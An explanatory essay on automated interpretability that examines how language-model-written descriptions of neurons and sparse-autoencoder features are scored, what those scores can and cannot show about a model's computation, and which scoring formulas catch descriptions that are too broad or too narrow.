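# Limits of natural-language feature descriptions as a measure of understanding what a language model computes

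## How features are described and how the descriptions are scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to label the internal parts of another language model. An explainer model reads text on which a part was active and writes a short English description of what the part responds to. A scorer, usually another language model, then grades the description by how well it predicts the part's activity on other text. OpenAI published the method in 2023, and research groups have since run it on millions of model parts. They use the grades to judge individual descriptions and to compare techniques for dividing models into parts.

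### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and uses the last one to predict the next token. A neuron is one position in one of these lists. Its value at a given token is its activation, and the neuron "fires" at tokens where its activation is above zero. An obvious way to study a neuron is to gather the passages on which it fires and look for what they have in common.

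Often they have nothing in common. One neuron in a small language model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A leading hypothesis about the cause is superposition: the model represents more properties than it has neurons, so each property corresponds to a direction running across many neurons at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, set out to recover those directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the larger model's internal state. It takes the list of numbers x that the model holds at one token and computes

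c = ReLU(Mx + b)  and  x̂ = Mᵀc

where M and b are learned weights, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. Each entry of c is one feature. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises the total amount of activation, so at any one token most entries of c end up at zero. The result, as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread puts it, is an approximate decomposition of the model's state into a small set of active features out of a large pool.

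The word "feature" can refer to the output of a neuron or of an autoencoder unit. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of autoencoders for the company's Gemma models, describes a feature to lay readers as a detector that lights up when the model recognises a specific concept. This description assumes the link between the output and the concept, which a researcher still has to establish for each feature.

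Researchers began to automate feature descriptions because there were so many features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. A person who spent one minute labelling each would need about 130 working years. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) supplies autoencoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and these also have too many features to label by hand.

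### From activations to a description

Suppose a feature fires only on the token "stop", and only when "don't" or "won't" comes just before it. The example is invented, but it is based on a real neuron. The contribution notes to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron. At first, the researcher has only the feature and its index number, and doesn't know when it fires.

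The first step is to run the model over a large body of text and record where the feature fires and how strongly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens of web text, split into 256-token stretches. For the invented feature, this step produces a list of places such as "please don't stop here" (activation 9) and "the rain won't stop" (activation 5). In an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never fired in that sample, so this kind of pipeline cannot describe them.

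The choice of examples also affects the description. The simplest policy is to show the explainer the passages with the highest activations. If "don't stop" always produces stronger activations than "won't stop", the top passages will contain only "don't", and the explainer will probably write "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow. In a real case from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer saw only top examples and described one feature as the concept of a buffer. When it saw examples from the whole range of activations, it added cushions, zones, "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the description's fuzzing score (defined below) rose from 0.80 to 0.95. But broad sampling can also hide a pattern. For another feature, the top examples led to a clear description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on fuzzing, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions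 and articles that scored 0.57.

The explainer then writes the description. In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, it receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each and an instruction to keep the answer short. Brackets mark the tokens on which the feature fires, and their activations are listed after each passage. For the invented feature, a good answer would be "the word 'stop' after a negative contraction such as 'don't' or 'won't'". OpenAI's earlier, simpler format listed the tokens in a column with an activation beside each.

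Grading comes last, on passages the explainer has not seen. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) still describes this sequence of collecting, describing and testing prediction on new text as standard. The type of test varies.

### Simulation and OpenAI's 2023 study

The original test is simulation. The scorer receives the description and a new passage, without the real activations, and predicts an activation for every token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

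r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²]

where t runs over the tokens and a bar marks an average. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values. Predictions unrelated to the feature score 0 on average, so 0 is the guessing level, and scores can go lower. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of one of their autoencoders as an example. The description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, one about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than useless.

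In the sentence "They won't stop at the bus stop", with each word counted as one token, the invented feature fires only on the first "stop", so its activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0. A scorer with the good description predicts the same values, which gives a correlation of 1. A scorer with the careless description "the word 'stop'" predicts 8 on both occurrences, which gives a correlation of 0.65. Without "at the bus stop", the careless description also gets a correlation of 1. The score therefore depends on both the description and the passages chosen for the test.

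Choosing the passages is difficult because features fire so rarely. Most of the features that Paulo and colleagues studied were active in less than 0.1% of their text, so a handful of random passages would usually contain no firing at all, and the correlation is undefined when activation never varies. The usual solution is top-and-random sampling, which mixes passages containing the feature's strongest activations with passages drawn at random. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one version. It cuts text into 64-token fragments, rescales activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, shows GPT-4 five of the twenty strongest fragments, and has GPT-3.5 simulate the feature on five other strong fragments and five random ones. Paulo and colleagues accept the practice because it gives a steadier estimate from few passages, but note that it biases the result towards the top of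 the activation range.

OpenAI's study applied simulation on a far larger scale than any earlier labelling effort. GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and also served as the simulator. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), explains that the researchers ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 excerpts and that GPT-4 wrote each description from the top 20. The researchers reported scores on random text separately from top-and-random scores, which were more encouraging. They did so partly because a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that holds across all text.

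Most descriptions still scored poorly. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and it considered most of these neurons not very interesting. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones. Atkinson and Feucht reported an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. The same study then searched that layer for directions across many neurons, adjusting each direction to raise its score, and reached an average of 0.718. Because the search optimised the score itself, this is evidence that high-scoring directions exist, but rather weak evidence that GPT-2 XL uses them. The result did suggest that single neurons might be the wrong thing to label, and much of this work soon moved to sparse autoencoders.

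OpenAI released the descriptions with the strongest-activating, mid-range and random excerpts for each neuron, so that others could rescore the descriptions. According to an August 2023 notice in the project's code repository, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the recorded activations contain a small error, with a median of 0.009 in the smaller GPT-2 model.

### Treating a description as a classifier

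Simulation involves predicting how strongly a feature fires at each token, but Paulo and colleagues argue that whether it fires matters more. Because an autoencoder feature is nearly always at zero, a predictor that gives the feature's average non-zero value wherever it should fire, and zero everywhere else, would capture most of the variation. On this view, a description is a classifier that sorts text into firing and non-firing, and the ordinary measures for classifiers apply.

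Two of these are precision and recall. Precision is the share of cases fitting the description in which the feature fires. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the description covers. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and a text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 60 of them after "don't" and 40 after "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers all 100 firings, so its recall is 1, but its precision is only 0.1. "The word 'stop' after 'don't'" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used low precision and low recall to explain why it wanted alternatives to simulation. Paulo and colleagues developed that work into four scores that need only text.

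In detection, the scorer reads the description and five whole passages at a time, and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in each passage, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no. "The rain won't stop" should get a 1 and "the bakery opens at six" a 0. The scorer does not have to locate the firing token. The detection score is the share of correct answers. The main experiments of Paulo and colleagues used 100 firing passages for each feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-firing ones.

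Fuzzing applies the same kind of test to single tokens. The scorer receives passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marking is right. In "The rain won't stop," where the feature fires on "stop," marking "rain" would be wrong. EleutherAI made its wrong examples by taking passages on which the feature fires and marking random tokens on which it does not. The score is again the share of correct answers.

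Surprisal uses a language model's probabilities in place of its answers. If a description is relevant to a passage, a model that has just read the description should find the passage easier to predict. For each passage x and description z the procedure computes

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where z₀ is a fixed filler description, "Various unrelated sentences". If the log-probability of "the rain won't stop" is −20 with the real description and −23 with the filler, the gain is 3. For the bakery sentence the gain should be close to zero or negative. A gain for one passage is not yet a score for the description. That comes from the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn firing passage has a larger gain than a randomly drawn non-firing one.

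Embedding scoring takes the least compute of the four methods. A small model (Paulo and colleagues used one with 400 million parameters) converts the description and each passage into vectors d and p, whose cosine similarity is d·p / (‖d‖‖p‖). The embedding score is the AUROC, the fraction of pairs of one firing and one non-firing passage in which the firing passage is more similar to the description. If two firing passages have similarities of 0.62 and 0.41, and three non-firing passages have 0.50, 0.30 and 0.22, the firing passage ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the score is 5/6, or about 0.83.

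Paulo and colleagues also proposed an intervention score, which is based on the model's output after a researcher changes the feature, so it is a different kind of evidence.

### Guessing levels and prices

An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, whatever the mix of passages, and so is a detection or fuzzing score of 0.5 when half of the examples are positive. Simulation scores are not comparable with these, because a simulation score of 0.5 is a fairly good result. Paulo and colleagues checked this chance level by scoring descriptions assigned to features at random, and found a median of 0.51 on detection, fuzzing and embedding. Their real descriptions had medians of about 0.74, 0.76 and 0.68, respectively. The real and random scores overlap a good deal. On embedding, a quarter of the random descriptions scored above 0.57 and a quarter of the real ones scored below it, so a score near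 0.57 is very little evidence of whether a feature's description is better than a random one.

The newer scores spread in large part because they cost less. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of grading 100,000 features on 100 passages each with two models as scorers, but they did not estimate the cost of surprisal scoring separately.

| Score | Guessing level | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
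|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, token by token | 0 | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Simulation, all at once | 0 | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Fuzzing | 0.5 | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 0.5 | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Embedding | 0.5 | 4,000 | about $50, with an embedding model | – |

Simulation is expensive because the scorer must supply a number for every token. The all-at-once variant avoids writing the numbers out one by one, but it needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its own prompt, which the providers of leading closed models did not offer. Paulo and colleagues add that the fairest comparison is between simulation with Claude and fuzzing or detection with Llama, because Llama gives lower simulation scores but the two models agree closely on fuzzing and detection. On that basis, scoring an autoencoder with 16 million features would cost about $5 million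 with all-at-once simulation and about $94,000 with detection. Writing the descriptions costs far less than either, about $200 per million features in their set-up. Most of the cost is therefore in scoring, which gives a laboratory that wants to score every feature a strong reason to choose a cheap method.

Scores that take little compute also vary between implementations, and the score achievable by guessing can change even when the name doesn't. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, includes a description score modelled on detection. Its scorer sees 14 passages per feature: two with top activations, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten drawn at random. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* (2025), the score is plain accuracy over the 14. The feature almost never fires on random passages, so a scorer that ignored the description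 and answered "none" every time would be right on about ten passages and score 0.71. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports using the same pipeline, but with ten passages sampled by activation and two at random. If its researchers did run that mix, a scorer could get about 0.86 by always answering "all". EleutherAI had avoided this problem in 2024 by using balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on firing and non-firing examples, so that guessing scores 0.5.

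A description can score well above the guessing level and still predict poorly when a neuron fires. OpenAI explained a score of 0.8 as meaning that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour on the text that activates it most. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the descriptions that GPT-4 had graded best, those for the top 0.6% of neurons, as predictions of when those neurons fire. Their precision was 0.64 and their recall 0.50, so the neurons did not fire in more than a third of the cases that fitted a description, and half of the firings occurred in cases that did not fit.

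## What a description claims and what understanding would require

Precision and recall treat a description as a prediction about when a neuron fires, but readers usually infer more from it. In 2023, OpenAI listed this problem among the limitations of its own work, using the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. "Fires on full stops" describes both cases, and any score that only compares predicted with actual firing would be the same for both.

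### Four claims in one description

A phrase such as "full stops" can stand for at least four claims about a neuron, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | For the full-stop neuron | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| When it fires | It is active on full stops and on nothing else | Running the model on text with and without full stops |
| What information it carries | Its activation is enough to tell whether a token is a full stop | Training a small classifier on the activation |
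| What it does to later computation | It makes a capital letter more likely, or moves a sentence count on by one | Changing the activation and observing what the model does next |
| How the model computes it | Certain weights in earlier layers pick out the token and pass the result on | Tracing the steps from the input to the activation |

A neuron can carry information about things it does not fire on. A neuron that is active on every token except full stops carries the same information about full stops as one that is active only on full stops, but "fires on full stops" is true only of the second. A neuron also carries information about whatever tends to accompany the thing it fires on. In ordinary prose, the full-stop neuron's activation is good evidence that a sentence has ended and that a capital letter is coming. The model may use all, some or none of this information.

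*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives three conditions, adapted from earlier work by Harding, for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. First, the activations must correlate with the property well enough to train a classifier on them. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. Third, it must be possible to mislead the model by inserting the information where it doesn't belong. For example, if a researcher switched on the full-stop neuron after a comma, the model should behave as though a sentence had just ended. Simulation, detection and the other scores that need only text provide evidence about only the first condition, because they don't involve changing anything inside the model.

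*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* similarly distinguishes concepts that a neuron encodes from concepts that the model uses. In its example, two neurons share the description "numerical values", but the one in the first layer might detect a number while the one in a middle layer might compare two numbers. Its causal test therefore used two different tasks for each concept.

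Even a successful experiment on the neuron's effects would leave the mechanism unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. Similarly, researchers could establish that the full-stop neuron makes capital letters more likely without knowing which earlier parts of the model make it fire or which later parts it acts through. OpenAI acknowledged that its method related a neuron's behaviour only to the input text, and did not cover the neuron's later effects or the mechanism behind its firing. It concluded that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on text unlike the test text, since they only describe a correlation.

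### Predicting a quantity and explaining it

A bird guidebook can be accurate enough to identify every bird in a wood, but philosophers of science agree that its entries don't explain how a species develops or behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* calls this kind of account "merely descriptive". Philosophers disagree about what an explanation adds to a description, and feature descriptions count as better explanations under some of their theories than under others.

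The most generous account of explanation is the one Carl Hempel developed in the mid-twentieth century. According to Woodward's *Explanation*, Hempel took an explanation to be a sound deductive argument with a law of nature among its premises. A feature description can take that form: this neuron fires on full stops, this token is a full stop, therefore the neuron fires here. But the first premise may not be a law. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) contrasts "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with a statement that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald. Both may be true, but the second is true by coincidence and gives no reason to expect the next member to be bald. Given OpenAI's warning about unfamiliar text, a high-scoring description could also be a coincidental generalisation.

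Wesley Salmon's theory of explanation is harder to satisfy than Hempel's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Hempel's account concerns only logical form, while Salmon's requires real processes and entities that connect the explanation to what it explains. A description that says only which text makes a feature fire leaves out those processes, even if it is reliable.

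Interventionist philosophers take a third approach. They hold that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, so a person who has it can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Two such questions about the full-stop neuron are "What if this full stop had been a comma?" and "What if the neuron had stayed at zero?" A reader can answer the first from a correct description, so the description is more than a record of past firings. Ordinary text is a poor test of that answer because full stops, sentence endings and capital letters nearly always occur together, but passages containing "3.14" or "Dr. Smith" would separate them. A reader can't answer the second question from the description, and that question matters more to anyone who wants to know what the neuron is for.

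Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the difference in terms of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values sᵢ closely match the model's activations xᵢ at each layer i, over some range of inputs. A complete catalogue of accurate feature descriptions would come close to meeting the second definition, since it would predict activations at every layer. But each entry would predict an activation directly from the text, without the steps by which one layer produces the next, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to include. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they wonder whether counting and categorising a model's features differs much from naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact.

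### What the scores are supposed to measure

The same doubt applies to the names people give the scores. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. An arithmetic exam printed in tiny type, for example, partly tests eyesight. Ayonrinde and Jaburi trace the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, and add that researchers who agree on the data and the statistics can still disagree about what a result means, because they start from different theories. A detection score of 0.95 could count as near-complete understanding to someone who thinks a feature is fully characterised by when it fires, but only as a starting point to someone who cares about what the feature does.

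*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tests only whether description scores are consistent, which it calls a precondition for any claim that they are valid.

A low score is especially weak evidence that a feature is uninterpretable, because the score also depends on the explainer, the scorer and the language of the description. OpenAI found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well, and suggested that some neurons might represent single concepts for which people have no word. In these cases, a low score would reflect the limits of GPT-4 or of English, and a better explainer might raise the score for the same neuron. High scores are also ambiguous, because a crude description can do well on easy passages.

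### The case for prediction

Defenders of these scores can reply that accounts of mechanism are easy to invent and hard to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two groups analysed the same algorithmic task and reached apparently valid explanations with contradictory mechanisms. They also cite work in which plausible explanations turned out to be incomplete or entirely made up. Anyone with access to the model can check a prediction about new text by running the passage and seeing whether the neuron fires, and a wrong prediction counts against the description whoever wrote it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid only if it makes testable predictions, and they rank success on data that was unavailable when the explanation was written among the three most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

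A fuller account, too, must predict when a neuron fires. If the full-stop neuron counts sentences by firing once at the end of each, it has to fire at the ends of sentences. A researcher who finds it firing on commas instead can reject the account without experimenting on the model's internals. The test can be made much harder by seeking out data to break the explanation, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish from new data that resembles the old. A description that survives a determined search for counterexamples deserves more trust than one tested only on random passages.

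There is a strong case for requiring a description to predict when a neuron fires, but that isn't enough to establish what the neuron does, however much text is used to test it. The neuron's effect also depends on its outgoing weights, which don't influence when it fires. Two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming weights would fire identically on any passage, yet one could push the model towards capital letters while the other helped it count sentences. Tests of firing can therefore rule out accounts of a neuron's function, but they can't distinguish between accounts that predict the same firing.

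Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on what a person wants to do with it, so guarantees about a safety-critical system may need far more precision than monitoring or steering a model. Someone searching a large collection for features related to medicine may need only a correct claim about when a feature fires, but someone who wants to remove a behaviour by switching features off needs a correct claim about what those features affect.

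### When the prediction itself is unclear

The defence of prediction assumes that a description makes a definite one. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* challenges that assumption. To make a description E testable, it takes the meaning of E to be a set of strings, written ⟦E⟧, and reads the description as the claim that a neuron with activation a satisfies

a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in ⟦E⟧

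for every test string q. The difficulty is in deciding which strings belong in the set. One of OpenAI's descriptions reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". A question mark ends a sentence but is not a period, and the description doesn't settle whether the neuron should fire on it. Another description is "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s". Both name a general category and then a narrower one inside it, and leave the status of everything in between open. Even "years between 2000 and 2003" could include or exclude the years at either end.

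More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which leaves their scope unclear. For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. In conversation, people can ask the speaker what they meant, but someone using a description written by GPT-4 has nobody to ask.

The grade a vague description gets depends on how the scorer reads it. Suppose a neuron fires only on full stops, and a test contains 50 full stops, 25 question marks and 25 commas. A scorer that takes "specifically periods" to exclude question marks gets all 100 right, while one that takes it to include them gets 75. The wording allows both readings. OpenAI's researchers removed ambiguous sentences from their test sets, so vagueness is a separate problem from the errors reflected in the measured precision and recall of their descriptions.

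*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* considers restricting explainers to a less ambiguous part of English, but argues that readers would then need special training. If they need training anyway, a programming language or another formalism with exact rules might be better.

### Descriptions in a structured language

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) took up that suggestion by designing a small language for describing features, modelled on the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. They surveyed thousands of features by hand and added a component whenever a recurring pattern required one, until they could describe every feature they had examined. The language has three basic components.

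| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | [:symbol color:] | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | [:lexeme color:] | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | [:field color:] | Members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |

A description in this language can join components in sequence, offer alternatives, mark a component as optional or limit a match to a context. For example, a description of a colour word in the context of politics would match "Green Party" but not "green apple". An explainer would have to choose between the symbol for a full stop and a field for sentence-ending punctuation, which would make clear whether the description includes question marks.

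The experiment kept most of the usual procedure but changed the language of the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini wrote and graded descriptions of 100 autoencoder features per layer, from one set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B. Boggust and colleagues compared the structured descriptions with English ones from two prompts, one based on OpenAI's method and the other on Paulo and colleagues'. They report that the structured language performs on par with English, though their statistical tests, which allowed a shortfall of up to 5%, support this more firmly for some measures than others. They established parity on all three sets of features for clarity, which measures whether text generated from the description activates the feature, but only on GPT-2 Small for detection. The structured descriptions beat those from the OpenAI-style prompt on several measures, including clarity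 on all three sets.

The descriptions differed more clearly in consistency. For each sampled GPT-2 feature, the explainer wrote five descriptions, each from a different random selection of the passages on which the feature fires. The structured descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the OpenAI-style prompt and 0.0% for the other. Counting exact matches favours a short, restricted language, because two English sentences can differ in wording and mean the same thing. The structured descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, against 55 and 139 for the other two. But even the structured descriptions differed in about two-thirds of comparisons, so English wording can't be the only source of inconsistency.

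Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people could use the descriptions. They recruited 24 AI experts from their own institution and chose 12 GPT-2 features that had accurate descriptions in both formats. Each participant read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature, plus one near miss that should not. The score was the feature's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the near miss. On 9 of the 12 features, participants did as well or better with the structured descriptions.

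The English descriptions tended to mislead people with extra detail. One feature fired on forms of "expected to", and its English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation about the future. A participant therefore wrote a sentence that only mentioned the phrase, as a near miss that should not activate the feature, but it activated the feature strongly. English descriptions worked much better than structured ones for two features. One of these fired on days of the week inside full sentences, and the structured description [:field days of the week:] led people to write single words such as "Monday", which barely activated it. Participants asked more questions about the English descriptions than about the structured ones, which is some evidence against the worry that people need special training to use structured descriptions.

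The study is small. Its features already had accurate descriptions, so it measures how well readers understand a correct claim about when a feature fires. Participants answered no questions about what the features do inside the model. The language makes it clearer how the parts of a description combine, but the English words inside the brackets can still be vague. Boggust and colleagues give the example of [:field musician:] for a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians. This description wrongly suggests that the feature would fire strongly on "guitarist".

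### One description for several meanings

A clear description can still omit part of what a feature responds to. Boggust and colleagues say that their language for describing features doesn't solve this problem. It can list alternatives to describe a simple polysemantic feature, such as one that fires on clothing and on the name Ernest, but for a feature that responds to many unrelated things, the list becomes long and incoherent.

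*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical autoencoder feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens in total, but whose description names only Socrates. A test on random passages would probably include neither, so it would not reveal the omission.

Their framework begins with the use that researchers want to make of features. Someone who traces part of a model's output to a feature needs to know which concept the feature stands for, and that is ambiguous if the feature stands for several. Zhang and Wang call a set of features that supports this kind of tracing an "atomic interpretable unit basis". They derive five criteria for it:

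- no two features should duplicate the same concept
- the features should together cover all the relevant concepts
- each feature should stand for one concept
- no feature should go unused
- only a few features should be active on any one input

They also argue that some features should count for more than others in judging an autoencoder. They define the dominance of feature i on an input x as its share of the total activation,

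ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

where fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation. If three features are active at 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the autoencoders they examined, which had thousands of features each, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input. An average that gives every feature equal weight could hide problems in these few.

Zhang and Wang's test, DAME, sorts features into quarters by average dominance and samples from each. For each question, the scorer reads the description and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and ranks the passages by activation. The score is the share of questions with the whole order right, and random guessing would get one in six. Zhang and Wang also checked the test on 80 synthetic features, comparing each correct description with one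 that swapped the high and middle activations. DAME scored the correct description higher in all 80 cases, while scores based on whether a feature fires did so in at most 22.

Zhang and Wang then evaluated more than 600 autoencoders and over 28,000 features. Ranking accuracy averaged 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is statistically significant but small. It appeared in 65.2% of the autoencoders, and two of the seven autoencoder designs showed no significant gap. Low ranking accuracy is also only indirect evidence that a feature mixes meanings, because the explainer may have described a single complicated concept badly. To address this, Zhang and Wang tested 210 synthetic autoencoders whose concepts they knew in advance, without using a language model as judge. Overall, the dominant features were again less likely to fire for only one concept.

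Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those "contributing most to model computation", but dominance is a feature's share of the autoencoder's activation, which doesn't measure how much the model's output would change without the feature. They recognise this distinction elsewhere, when they say that their five criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal use.

Zhang and Wang give an example that is the reverse of OpenAI's full-stop neuron. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, a small language model, one feature fires on definite articles ("the") and another on possessives such as "whose". In the sample they fired 316 and 57 times and overlapped only 7 times, so accurate descriptions of their firing would differ. But the directions that the two features add to the model's state are similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each direction, at equal strength,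 in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both raised the model's score for the word "aim", one in 15 prompts and the other in 16, and the overall patterns of change had a cosine similarity of 0.94. This single pair shows that features that fire differently can have similar effects, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

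## Which mistakes each score can detect

A description of when a feature fires can be wrong in two ways. It can be too broad and fit text on which the feature doesn't fire, or too narrow and leave out text on which it does. Some descriptions are both. The usual scores differ in how much they drop for each mistake, and several barely drop when a description is too broad.

### Scores as comparisons between two lists

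*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that scoring methods that look very different have the same form. Each starts with a set of inputs, which may be passages, tokens or images. The activation vector a lists the feature's activation on each input, and the concept vector c lists the degree to which the described concept is present in each input, from 0 to 1. The score s(a, c) measures how well the two vectors agree. In simulation, c contains the scorer's predicted activations, and s is their correlation with the real ones. In a common test with human raters, people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether the description fits each one. In this test, c contains the share of raters who said yes for each input, and s is the fraction of these inputs for which that share is at least half.

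The framework covers 19 earlier evaluations of vision and language models. It separates four choices a researcher makes: which inputs to use, whether to compare whole inputs or smaller pieces such as tokens, where the concept vector comes from, and which formula compares the lists. Changing any of these can change a description's score. Oikarinen and colleagues focused on the formula, and only for descriptions of what makes a unit fire.

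Their introductory example is a neuron that fires only on pets. The six test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron's activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for "animal" is all ones. Precision, recall and intersection over union (IoU) can each compare the activation vector with a concept vector. IoU is the number of images on which the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number on which at least one of these is true.

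| Description | Images that fit it | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the same for "animal" as for "pet" because it doesn't count the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which "animal" wrongly includes. Precision doesn't count the cat that "dog" leaves out, so "dog" and "pet" have the same precision. IoU counts both kinds of mistake, so it is the only one of the three scores that is higher for "pet" than for both "animal" and "dog".

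The test with human raters measures recall, since it uses only inputs on which the neuron fires strongly, so "animal" would pass. Some papers call this measure precision because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, rather than treating the description as a prediction about the neuron. This swaps the meanings of precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a formula able to detect both mistakes.

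### Deleting and adding labels

To test the formulas more generally, Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons with a known or best-fitting concept and introduced errors into the concept vector. The missing labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable formula should score the altered vector lower than the original in both tests.

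They rescaled every formula to run from 0 to 1, then measured the share of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. A formula passed only if the score fell by that much for more than 90% of neurons on each test, both for real neurons and for simulated ones that fired exactly when their concept was present.

Five of the 18 formulas passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is traced by lowering the cut-off for counting a concept as present. The table gives the results on real neurons for these five and for the formulas behind several common scores.

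| Formula | Where it appears | Neurons whose score fell with missing labels | Neurons whose score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Human judgements of top examples | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | Tests on text written to fit the description | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | Detection with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUROC | Embedding and surprisal scores | 95.0% | 59.2% |
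| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | OpenAI's simulation score | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | Simulation on random text | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | Combined tests of precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | Tests on labelled images | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Cosine similarity | – | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | – | 95.6% | 99.5% |

Deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so precision rises about as often as it falls. Balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it is not sensitive to descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI's use of it in 2024 fixed the expected score for guessing at 0.5 but did not correct this weakness.

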